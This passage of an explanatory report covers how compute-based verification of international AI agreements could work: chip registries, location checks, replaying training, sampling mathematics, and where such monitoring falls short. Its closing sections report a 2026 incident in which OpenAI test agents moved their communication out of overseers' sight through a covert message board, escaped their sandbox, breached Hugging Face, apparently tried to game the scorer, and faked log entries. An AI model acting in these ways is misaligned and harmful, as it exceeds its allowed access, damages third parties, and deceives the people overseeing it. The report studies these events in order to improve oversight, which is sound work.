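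Espionage contributed to the breakdown by giving Iraq a respectable reason to refuse inspections and making it harder for other governments to insist on them. Iraq had also obstructed inspections from the start, and the Security Council was divided over sanctions. For almost four years there were no inspectors in the country, and other governments had to guess what weapons remained. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stockpiles that no longer existed.

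Compute monitoring would be at least as tempting a cover for spying, because an inspector inside a leading AI laboratory might see training methods worth billions to a competitor, as well as military projects that run on the same chips.

### Confidentiality, vetting and yes-or-no answers

Inspectorates protect secrets partly through rules on what their staff may pass on. The IAEA's standard agreement forbids the Agency to give what it learns to any state or company, but lets its Board and staff have what they need for their work. The Additional Protocol requires a procedure for handling suspected leaks and conditions of employment that protect confidential information. The chemical inspectors' rules are in a separate annex, which has the same legal force as the convention's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.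 After a challenge inspection, the details would stay with the OPCW's Secretariat.

Monitors should preferably take less information away with them, because rules can deter a leak but cannot reverse one. The IAEA can examine especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises instead of keeping copies. An AI developer could likewise let inspectors read its training logs on a computer in its own building and leave with only their conclusions.

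The United States wanted firmer protection, so its Additional Protocol lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains these terms to the Senate. An exclusion protects secrets better than managed access does, because the state doesn't have to offer inspectors any substitute for access. That would also make exclusions dangerous in an agreement on AI, since a government could attach a military purpose to almost any large data centre.

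Governments also vet the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Secretariat sends all members the names, nationalities and qualifications of proposed inspectors, and each member has 30 days to reply. No national of the accusing or accused state may join a challenge inspection. The IAEA's Additional Protocol speeds up vetting by treating three months' silence as consent.

A state can use vetting to weaken an inspection without refusing it. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. Iran had the formal right to do this, though the Director General condemned the decision. For an AI monitor, if either the United States or China accused the other, a ban on nationals of both would also exclude most of the people who have built frontier models. The monitor would have to train specialists from other countries well before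 any dispute.

Some instruments can let inspectors check a fact without seeing the secret data behind it. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing the weapons' design. A detector would measure the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer behind an *information barrier* would compare the result with agreed limits. The inspector would see only a green or red light. Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a simpler version, in which the inspected state can limit the analysis of a sample to checking whether a listed chemical is present.

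Both sides have to trust such a device. The host worries that it secretly records more than it displays, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. One solution is to build several identical devices together, choose one at random for the inspection, and let the inspectors take another apart. Engineers hope to design similar checks for AI chips that might confirm a computation stayed within a limit without exposing the code or the data. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that research done now could reduce the costs and security concerns of a later agreement.

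A yes-or-no device can check only what its designers chose in advance. One that checked Iraq's declared reactor fuel in 1990 would have correctly shown a green light, even though Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program.

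## Can an outside body verify what AI chips are used for?

In 2026, an outside body can only partly verify what AI chips are used for. If governments let inspectors in, it could already count the chips and check that they are in the buildings their owners declared. It could not yet prove to a distrustful government what the chips had computed.

A monitor would have to count the chips that factories make, trace them to their owners, confirm where they are, check what they compute, and look for undeclared data centres. A failure at an early step undermines the later ones, because nobody can check what an unregistered chip computes.

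### From the factory to the owner

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a complete system for verifying rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Monitoring would start at the plants that can make chips with the fine circuitry that efficient AI training needs. The world had fewer than two dozen of these in 2023, and cameras on their key machines could show how many silicon wafers each plant finished. The firms that cut the wafers into chips and package them are more numerous, so the monitor would need a record of every handover, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. Finally, a directory would link each chip's serial number to an owner, who would have to report any resale or loss.

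*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. It rates chip registries as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Analysts can already use customs data to look for shipments that reach a forbidden buyer through a third country.

The main gap is the chips that companies sold before any register existed. In 2023, Shavit estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of them and warned that governments might be unable to find many. Sales have grown enormously since. A register that opened tomorrow would be incomplete for years, although the missing chips would matter less as they wore out and newer ones outperformed them.

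### Is the chip where its owner declared it?

The simplest check is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could start this immediately. It takes a lot of labour and works only where the host admits the inspectors.

A chip could also report its own position. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Servers in several countries can narrow down the region. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The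 method gives only a rough location, which may make it easier for a secretive owner to accept. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from somewhere other than the chip's location.

Location checks are closer to practical use than most other hardware measures, partly because the United States wants to know whether exported chips end up in China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that uses these delays to estimate which country a chip is in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced AI chips under American export controls. Such a law would give this data to the US government, but an international monitor would need an agreement to receive it, and Chinese manufacturers would have to build a similar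 function into their own chips.

### Signs of what a chip is doing

To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one rents, for how long and with what network connections. Software can also guess the type of work from signs such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Even that rate would produce 500 wrong labels in every 10,000 jobs. The tests also involved users who had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who do.

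Electricity meters are a cruder tool because a climate simulation can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, as a training run does. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

The chips could keep better records themselves. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but the counters are meant for debugging and software can access them, so an owner might falsify the figures. The H100 can also run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't see into, and then certify which program ran there. In the versions that Ansari reviewed, this did not yet work across groups of chips, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them.

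The monitoring device could also sit next to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes *network taps*, devices that both sides have examined and that intercept the data passing between chips. A secure processor would compare this traffic with the work the operator declared. Some versions could be added to chips already in use, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chip.

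How secure these devices have to be depends on who might attack them. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly look for weaknesses in software. A government laboratory can probably defeat the protection on any single chip it owns, but doing so on thousands of chips would be very expensive and would leave traces that inspectors could find. Ansari sees a more serious danger in a government planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, because every chip would then carry it. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, and does not expect anyone to make tampering impossible.

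Hardware that monitors a chip can often stop it too. In one proposed scheme, a chip would slow to 1 per cent of its speed when its licence expired. A monitor that issued the licences could therefore halt the chips, as it could if it held an approval key under Belfield's plan. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification devices that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A monitor meant only to observe could leave out the licensing function.

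### Repeating part of the work

The most thorough check on a declared training run is to do some of it again. Shavit's version would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the operator records the settings and the order of the data and logs a *hash* of this record. A hash is a short code that a computer derives from a file. Changing the file later would change the code, so the operator can't quietly rewrite the record.
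2. During training, the operator saves the model's weights at regular intervals. Each chip also pauses at random moments and logs a hash of the weights in its own memory.
3. Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips, and the operator has to produce a training record that explains them.
4. The monitor chooses a few intervals of the run. A *trusted cluster*, which is a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, loads the weights from the start of an interval, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.
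5. If they match closely enough, programs on the same cluster check whether the run obeyed the rules, for instance whether it stayed below a limit on computation. The inspectors learn the outcome but don't see the data or the weights.

Weights are good evidence of how a model was trained because the settings and data determine their values almost completely, and each chip holds millions or billions of them. If an operator invented a harmless training history for a forbidden model, that history would have to produce the same weights, which is very unlikely.

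Checking only some intervals avoids most of the work but can miss a lie that covers few of them. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates the odds for random audits of this kind. If the monitor checks each interval with a probability of one in ten, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of picking at least one of fifty false intervals, but only a 10 per cent chance of picking a false interval if there is just one. A long forbidden training run would need many false intervals, so this weakness matters less for training than for one short test whose result an operator had faked.

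### Why an honest repeat gives different numbers

Repeating a training run does not produce exactly the same weights, even if everybody is honest. Chips round their results, and a group of chips may add numbers in a different order each time. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the answer to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step builds on the last, so the weights of two honest runs gradually diverge.

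The monitor therefore has to accept results that differ by less than some tolerance. This tolerance must be loose enough for honest operators to pass but tight enough to make forgery difficult. Short intervals reduce the problem, because each repeat starts from the operator's saved weights and has little time to drift. Operators could also use software that fixes the order of the sums, though it may run more slowly.

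Nobody has shown that this kind of check would catch a determined cheater. It grew out of *proof-of-learning*, a method for proving who trained a model, and researchers have found ways to fool the original version. A government hiding a forbidden run would be a harder opponent, since it would know the true record and might spend more on the forgery than it had spent on the training. The monitor's one advantage is that the operator must commit to a record before learning which tests the monitor will use, so the monitor can keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does.

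Advance commitment works badly for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The data doesn't exist until training starts, so the operator can't record it beforehand. Shavit left this problem open in 2023, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning much more.

Another difficulty is that each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the trusted cluster, as with the radiation detectors for dismantled weapons. Cost matters too, and Shavit thinks operators would accept an extra 1 per cent on their computing bills much more readily than 20 per cent.

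### Accounting for every chip-hour

An operator's records can be accurate but incomplete. To find omissions, the monitor would add up the working time of all the chips and subtract the time spent on work it had verified. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, the unexplained hours could supply about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of a run of 10^25 FLOP. The monitor could conclude that this data centre had not carried out such a run by itself during the month.

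However, twenty-four data centres with the same gap could reach 10^25 FLOP if they were able to work together. The monitor therefore has to add up the gaps across all sites and estimate how efficiently an operator might have used the missing time. Chips running at full speed could have done two and a half times as much computation in each gap. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it is not easy to show that too few hours remain for a violation.

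### Can the network separate training from inference?

A monitor might avoid some of this work by making certain chips unsuitable for large training runs. When many chips train one model, they repeatedly exchange the adjustments each has calculated for the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each is about 200 gigabytes. During inference, the text entering and leaving a group of chips is much smaller, at about six kilobytes per thousand words.

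Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections and a very slow connection to everything outside. A model running on the group could answer questions normally, but the group could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without needing to see anyone's code. The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves, but at the rate assumed above they would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

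Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology would be enough. Ansari is more doubtful and calls limits built into the chips "speculative", but rates external limits on cluster size more favourably, as "near-term". The two judgements are compatible if inspectors control the cabling rather than relying on limits built into the chips.

Progress in training is the larger threat. Newer methods let distant groups of chips work for longer before they exchange results. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the groups exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. According to Ansari, startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, a limit that separates training from inference today will have to become stricter, and at some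 point it will interfere with inference as well. Even a perfect limit would prevent only large training runs, not harmful uses of inference.

### How many chips must inspectors examine?

Suppose a country has one million H100s and has promised not to carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, one chip performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a forbidden run of that length would need about 9,750 chips.

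Inspectors who choose chips at random need to pick only one of those 9,750. Let N be the total number of chips, d the number that took part in the forbidden run, and β the chance of missing them all that the inspectors are prepared to accept. The number to inspect is then approximately

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

With N = 1,000,000, d = 9,750 and β = 0.05, n is about 310. So small a sample is enough because nearly one chip in a hundred took part, so a random sample of 310 would miss all of them only about one time in twenty.

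Nuclear inspectors have used this formula for decades. In a statistics manual, the IAEA (1982) applied it to a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kilograms of uranium. Someone emptying whole items would have to empty 75 to remove 1,500 kilograms. Inspectors would need to check 470 items for a 95 per cent chance of including an empty one. The formula is an approximation that can slightly overstate how many items inspectors need to check. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method needs at most three fewer items in any case relevant to safeguards.

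A violator could instead spread the run over a year and use only about 800 chips. The inspectors would then have to examine about 3,700. But a monitor that checked 310 chips every month would examine about that many in a year anyway, so it would be about as likely to catch the slower run as the faster one, provided that inspections could recognise the forbidden work throughout. Shavit reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed calculation.

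Inspectors may also examine a misused chip and fail to detect the misuse. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA's chance of detection combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance of recognising the defect. If examining a misused chip reveals the misuse only one time in ten, inspectors need to examine ten times as many chips as they would with a perfect test. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a search for nuclear warheads in space. When inspectors sample only a small fraction of the objects, the chance of detection depends on that fraction multiplied by the recognition rate, so a larger sample can make up for a weaker test.

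The next table adds the limit of 10^24 FLOP from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty. All figures assume one million chips and a 95 per cent chance of detection.

| Forbidden run | Chips misused | Chips to inspect if misuse always shows | Chips to inspect if it shows one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in 30 days | 9,750 | 310 | 3,100 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 800 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
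| 10^24 FLOP in 30 days | 975 | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP in a year | 80 | 37,000 | 370,000 |

In the last case, the inspectors would have to examine more than a third of all the chips. Inspectors can find large violations by checking a small sample, but the sample they need grows quickly as the limit falls.

Multiplying by ten is also valid only if each inspection's chance of success is independent of the others. If one flaw in the logging software hid the misuse on every chip, the inspectors could examine all one million and find nothing. Part of the budget should therefore go to checking the same chips with different methods rather than to a larger sample.

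An operator could also spread a violation over several sites or types of chip. Bevill and colleagues give an invented but realistic example of an enrichment plant with three stocks of uranium. A diverter could reduce the chance of detection to 11.2 per cent by taking some material from each of two stocks. A compute monitor would have to work out its chance of detecting a violation across all sites together, even if each one looked well covered.

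For almost the same problem, with one million H100s and a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Shavit's equation gives about 7,700 inspections a year, roughly twice the 3,700 above. The figure is higher mainly because Shavit assumes a violator can use every chip at full speed and so needs only 314 chips for a year-long run. This raises the figure by more than the lower target of a 90 per cent chance of detection reduces it. The equation also allows for chips that happen to have logged nothing useful.

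A snapshot from early in a run can't prove that the run broke the limit, because the operator could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the limit. To catch smaller breaches, a monitor would have to set its own threshold at half the legal limit.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Monitoring 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Each inspector would check about four chips per working day, including searching for physical tampering. That pace may be realistic if operators send chips to a central site, but the estimate is not based on a trial.

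### Data centres that nobody declared

Random sampling covers only the chips on the register. To find unregistered chips, a monitor could look for large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, for heat on infrared images, or for unexplained purchases from companies that supply data centres. Baker and colleagues add financial audits and inspections of suspected sites.

These methods work best on large sites. At about 700 watts each, the 9,750 chips in the month-long run would draw nearly seven megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The 800 chips in the year-long run would draw less than 0.6 megawatts, and many ordinary industrial buildings use that much. A monitor that finds a suspicious building still has to establish that the equipment inside is for AI.

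Scher and Thiergart therefore think monitors should concentrate on chips and treat the search for hidden buildings as a supplement. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas almost anyone can put up a building. Better distributed training methods will also let many small sites act as one large one. Their approach depends heavily on the register, because comparing it with the declared inventories can show that chips are missing before anyone knows where to look.

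People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden site, because someone has to install and maintain the chips and write the software. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal or frightened those people are. A small military unit might keep a forbidden project secret for years, which would be hard for a company with thousands of employees.

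### How soon could any of this work?

Four studies have assessed the whole problem. They agree that inspectors, informants or existing records could provide some evidence now and that most technical methods need more work, but they differ on how long that work would take.

| Study | Available now or soon | Still to develop | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Secure features in chips, network taps, separate sensors | No overall estimate |
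| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Verification hardware in data centres and a data centre that all sides have verified | About five years of serious effort for rules on data centres |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections and cameras | Most other methods | Less than two years to design and test one add-on device; years for many other methods |
| Ansari | Inspections, cloud records, power monitoring | Metering on chips, proof of training | 18 months to four years for metering, then about four more years for it to spread |

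*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, judges that states could not verify rules introduced today on computation in data centres, but expects that they could after five years of serious effort. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, it assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so its forecast doesn't depend on training staying in a few enormous buildings.

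Ansari's figures add up to between five and a half and eight years for equipment inside new chips, which manufacturers have to design and sell before they can replace the old stock. Scher and Thiergart reach a shorter time partly because their add-on device could go onto chips already in data centres. They also assume strong political support and extensive access for inspectors. Governments that granted this access could begin verification before the more advanced technology was ready. If they refused, they would have to wait for devices that could verify chip use remotely, and Ansari's longer estimate would be the better guide.

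The agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people contributed to several of them. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the study by Baker and colleagues. Ansari took the estimate for new chips from earlier work by Onni Aarne and others, and Aarne also co-wrote the Oxford report. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the problems listed in the study.

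They would therefore combine six largely independent sources of evidence: features inside chips, network taps, separate sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a violator would have a one in eight chance of escaping all three. The benefit disappears if the methods share a weakness, for example if the same company supplies both the chips and the devices that monitor them.

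Delay is also risky. Ansari warns that China's investment in its own chip industry could end the concentration that makes a register practical. A monitor could start with factory records, inspections and random counts while engineers tested the harder checks on computation. If governments waited until every part was ready, they might lose track of the chips in the meantime.

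## What would a compute monitor miss?

A compute monitor would miss a good deal even if every large cluster were on the register, nobody had a hidden data centre, and the monitor had verified that each operator's training and inference matched its declaration. Developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. People copy weights and run them elsewhere, and a finished model can do more once somebody gives it tools or more time to reason. An operator can also declare a workload honestly and do harm with it, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

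### The same ability from less compute

MIRI's proposed agreement assumes that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the yearly factor is r, a model that takes C FLOP to train today can be matched with C/r^t FLOP after t years. At MIRI's assumed rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. If the factor were six, the developer would need about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

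Nobody knows r precisely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three to four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and found higher rates than earlier work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the published estimates and gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, and it tracks only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

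The table applies four of these rates to the 10^25 FLOP model. Training that model in a month today takes about 9,750 H100s, assuming as before that they run at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 30-day run | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,080 | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^23 | 270 | 15 months |
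| 10× | 10^23 | 98 | 12 months |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 | 7 months |

If operators had to register at 1,000 chips, only the threefold developer would still be on the register after two years, and it would barely meet the threshold.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies seldom publish their training compute, and partly because efficiency has several sources. One is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Most estimates also leave out improvements in the later stages of training, where developers have lately put much of their effort.

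A fixed compute threshold becomes too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch a particular dangerous ability. The compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A threshold for the frontier therefore has to rise at the same rate, while a threshold for the ability has to fall, perhaps threefold a year. At these rates, two thresholds that started out equal would be 225 times apart after two years.

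The EU uses one threshold for both purposes. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, and gives algorithmic improvements as a reason. But the political pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. By the following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP and the Commission had still not committed to a change. A higher threshold would ease the burden on developers of unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more of the models that reach today's frontier with relatively little compute.

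Treaty drafters don't agree on a number either. In the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, outright limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress at a rate of threefold per year.

### Weights that leave the building

Inspectors can visit the place where a model is trained, but the trained model is a file, and a file of 100 billion weights fits on a portable drive. The developer may publish the file or a thief may take it. Anyone with a copy and a few suitable chips can then run the model on a cluster too small for the monitor to track. A compute monitor could therefore record the training run accurately and still miss this later use.

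A service for millions of customers would still need a large data centre, so the monitor might notice copied weights being used on that scale. It would miss harm that needs only one copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inference is difficult to monitor because the monitor has to know about every copy. It suggests security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which the monitor would then watch closely. That might work against theft, but it would not help once a developer has published the weights.

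Whoever has the weights can also change them. Further training on a narrow task, or *fine-tuning*, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to Ansari. For the 10^25 FLOP model, that is under 10^23 FLOP, or at most about a hundred H100s running for a month. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model. A cloud company could still block some misuse from outside the model, but not by someone who runs a copy on their own hardware.

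### Changes after training

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. Its user can let it reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to software tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical case where a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain an ability if it answers at once, but only 10^24 if it works longer on each answer.

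*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to count both kinds of compute, by adding their logarithms with suitable weightings:

score = a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute).

If a and b were equal, a developer could cut training compute a hundredfold, use a hundred times as much inference compute, and keep the same score. The combined score is a better guide to ability than training compute alone, though the paper calls it imperfect. It would be awkward for a monitor to use because the inference term depends on how much compute each user devotes to each task, so a model would have no single score to register.

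*Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to govern inference directly and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The remaining gap is the hardest to close with better accounting, because the account of compute use may already be accurate. The gap is widest in internal deployment, where a model may run without the usual safeguards and there are no customers to report problems.

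In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they shared a store of software packages. The agents turned this store into a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two members of the research organisation METR and one of Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that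 hosts models and data for other developers. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model.

The agents got onto the internet through flaws in the package store, found Hugging Face passwords and keys that people had left exposed, and uploaded a data set built to make the company's servers reveal secrets. They then ran their own commands on those servers. According to OpenAI, they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI reports that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR's investigators think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

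Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had detected and contained an intrusion by an AI agent but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and still could not identify the model. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July, and the two companies matched their evidence the next day.

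OpenAI had seen earlier signs:

- **26 May:** an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** a security tool detected agents probing the network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** after the package store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

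### Which monitor could have noticed?

The answers here are inferences from the two reports, not findings in them.

A compute registry would almost certainly have missed the attack. The chips would have been in the declared building, running the declared test. Inspectors who repeated part of the computation could have confirmed that the model produced the outputs, but not whether the outputs were commands to someone else's server.

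A model evaluator might have warned of this beforehand, but only with access to the unreleased model and the right test. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could reason, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there came from the unsolved set. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. An evaluator who spent three days testing the product version on solvable tasks could therefore have found nothing wrong.

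Someone reading activity logs had the best chance of catching the breach. OpenAI says the system it now uses to scan agents' reasoning and actions would have alerted its security team more than a day beforehand, but this is the company's own claim about a system it expanded once it knew what to look for. The events of 27 June are better evidence, because staff using the tools they had then found a message board two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the board's significance. An outside reader might have misjudged it too, but would have had a duty to report it to someone who was not waiting for the test results.

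### Checking conduct without directing it

To supervise conduct, a monitor would first need incident reports that include near misses. The discovery of 27 June had harmed no outsider, so a rule that covered only damage would have left it out. Serious cases would also need an independent inquiry. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results, and it wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own team had less access than that at OpenAI. It spent six days on the premises and could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says that any important redactions are noted in the report. The agreed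 questions left out the company's safeguards, whereas a monitor with a proper mandate would choose its own questions.

A compute monitor would also need to audit logs, and this incident shows that agents can falsify them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but a hidden command ran instead and printed "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and better ones would be harder to detect. Operators should therefore keep logs where agents cannot reach them, and auditors should compare the logs with separate records, such as network traffic.

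The volume of text is also a problem. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

Random sampling would reduce the number of transcripts to read, but as with chips, it finds large violations much more easily than small ones. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000 and 1,200 of them used the board, a random sample of 100 transcripts would miss all 1,200 less than 2 per cent of the time. If only 12 had used it, the sample would miss all 12 about 96 per cent of the time.

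Finally, the monitor would need evidence of which model is running. An operator could register a hash of the weights of each model it connects to tools, and protected hardware could certify that the same weights are in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes something similar for evaluations, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Identifying the weights would not be enough, given that hundredfold difference in behaviour, so the record should also cover the model's instructions and tools, how long it may reason, and which safeguards are off.

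Customers' logs raise a separate difficulty, since they contain private conversations. A monitor could leave those alone and audit only the developer's internal use.

### Where supervision becomes control

A useful way to tell monitoring from control is to ask whether the operator can continue when the monitor disagrees. The operator can continue if the monitor only reads logs a week later or receives alerts as they happen, but not if an experiment needs the monitor's approval to begin or the monitor's alarm shuts it down. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity when they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is working on automatic shutdown in case nobody responds. An outside body that controlled this shutdown would decide which experiments at the company could continue. It could instead test that the shutdown works and report any occasion on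 which staff ignored an alert.

A monitor can also gain control in a less obvious way, through the evidence it demands. Under the draft treaty, for example, owners would have to switch off hardware whenever the monitor judged its own methods too weak. Governments can limit this control by letting the monitor specify what it must be able to establish and letting the operator choose how to prove it. If the proof fails, the monitor should report "unverified" and leave the consequence to the deciding body.

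### Is it enough to catch the largest runs?

Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that new dangers appear first in the largest training runs, so a monitor that catches those will give everyone else time to prepare. Some evidence suggests that small developers catch up more slowly than the usual figures imply. One well-known estimate puts a decade of efficiency gains at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that at 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as twentyfold, because the most important inventions help large runs most. Epoch AI estimates that the paper's results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the compute needed for a new ability would take nearly three years to fall tenfold. Epoch AI also points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders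 of magnitude.

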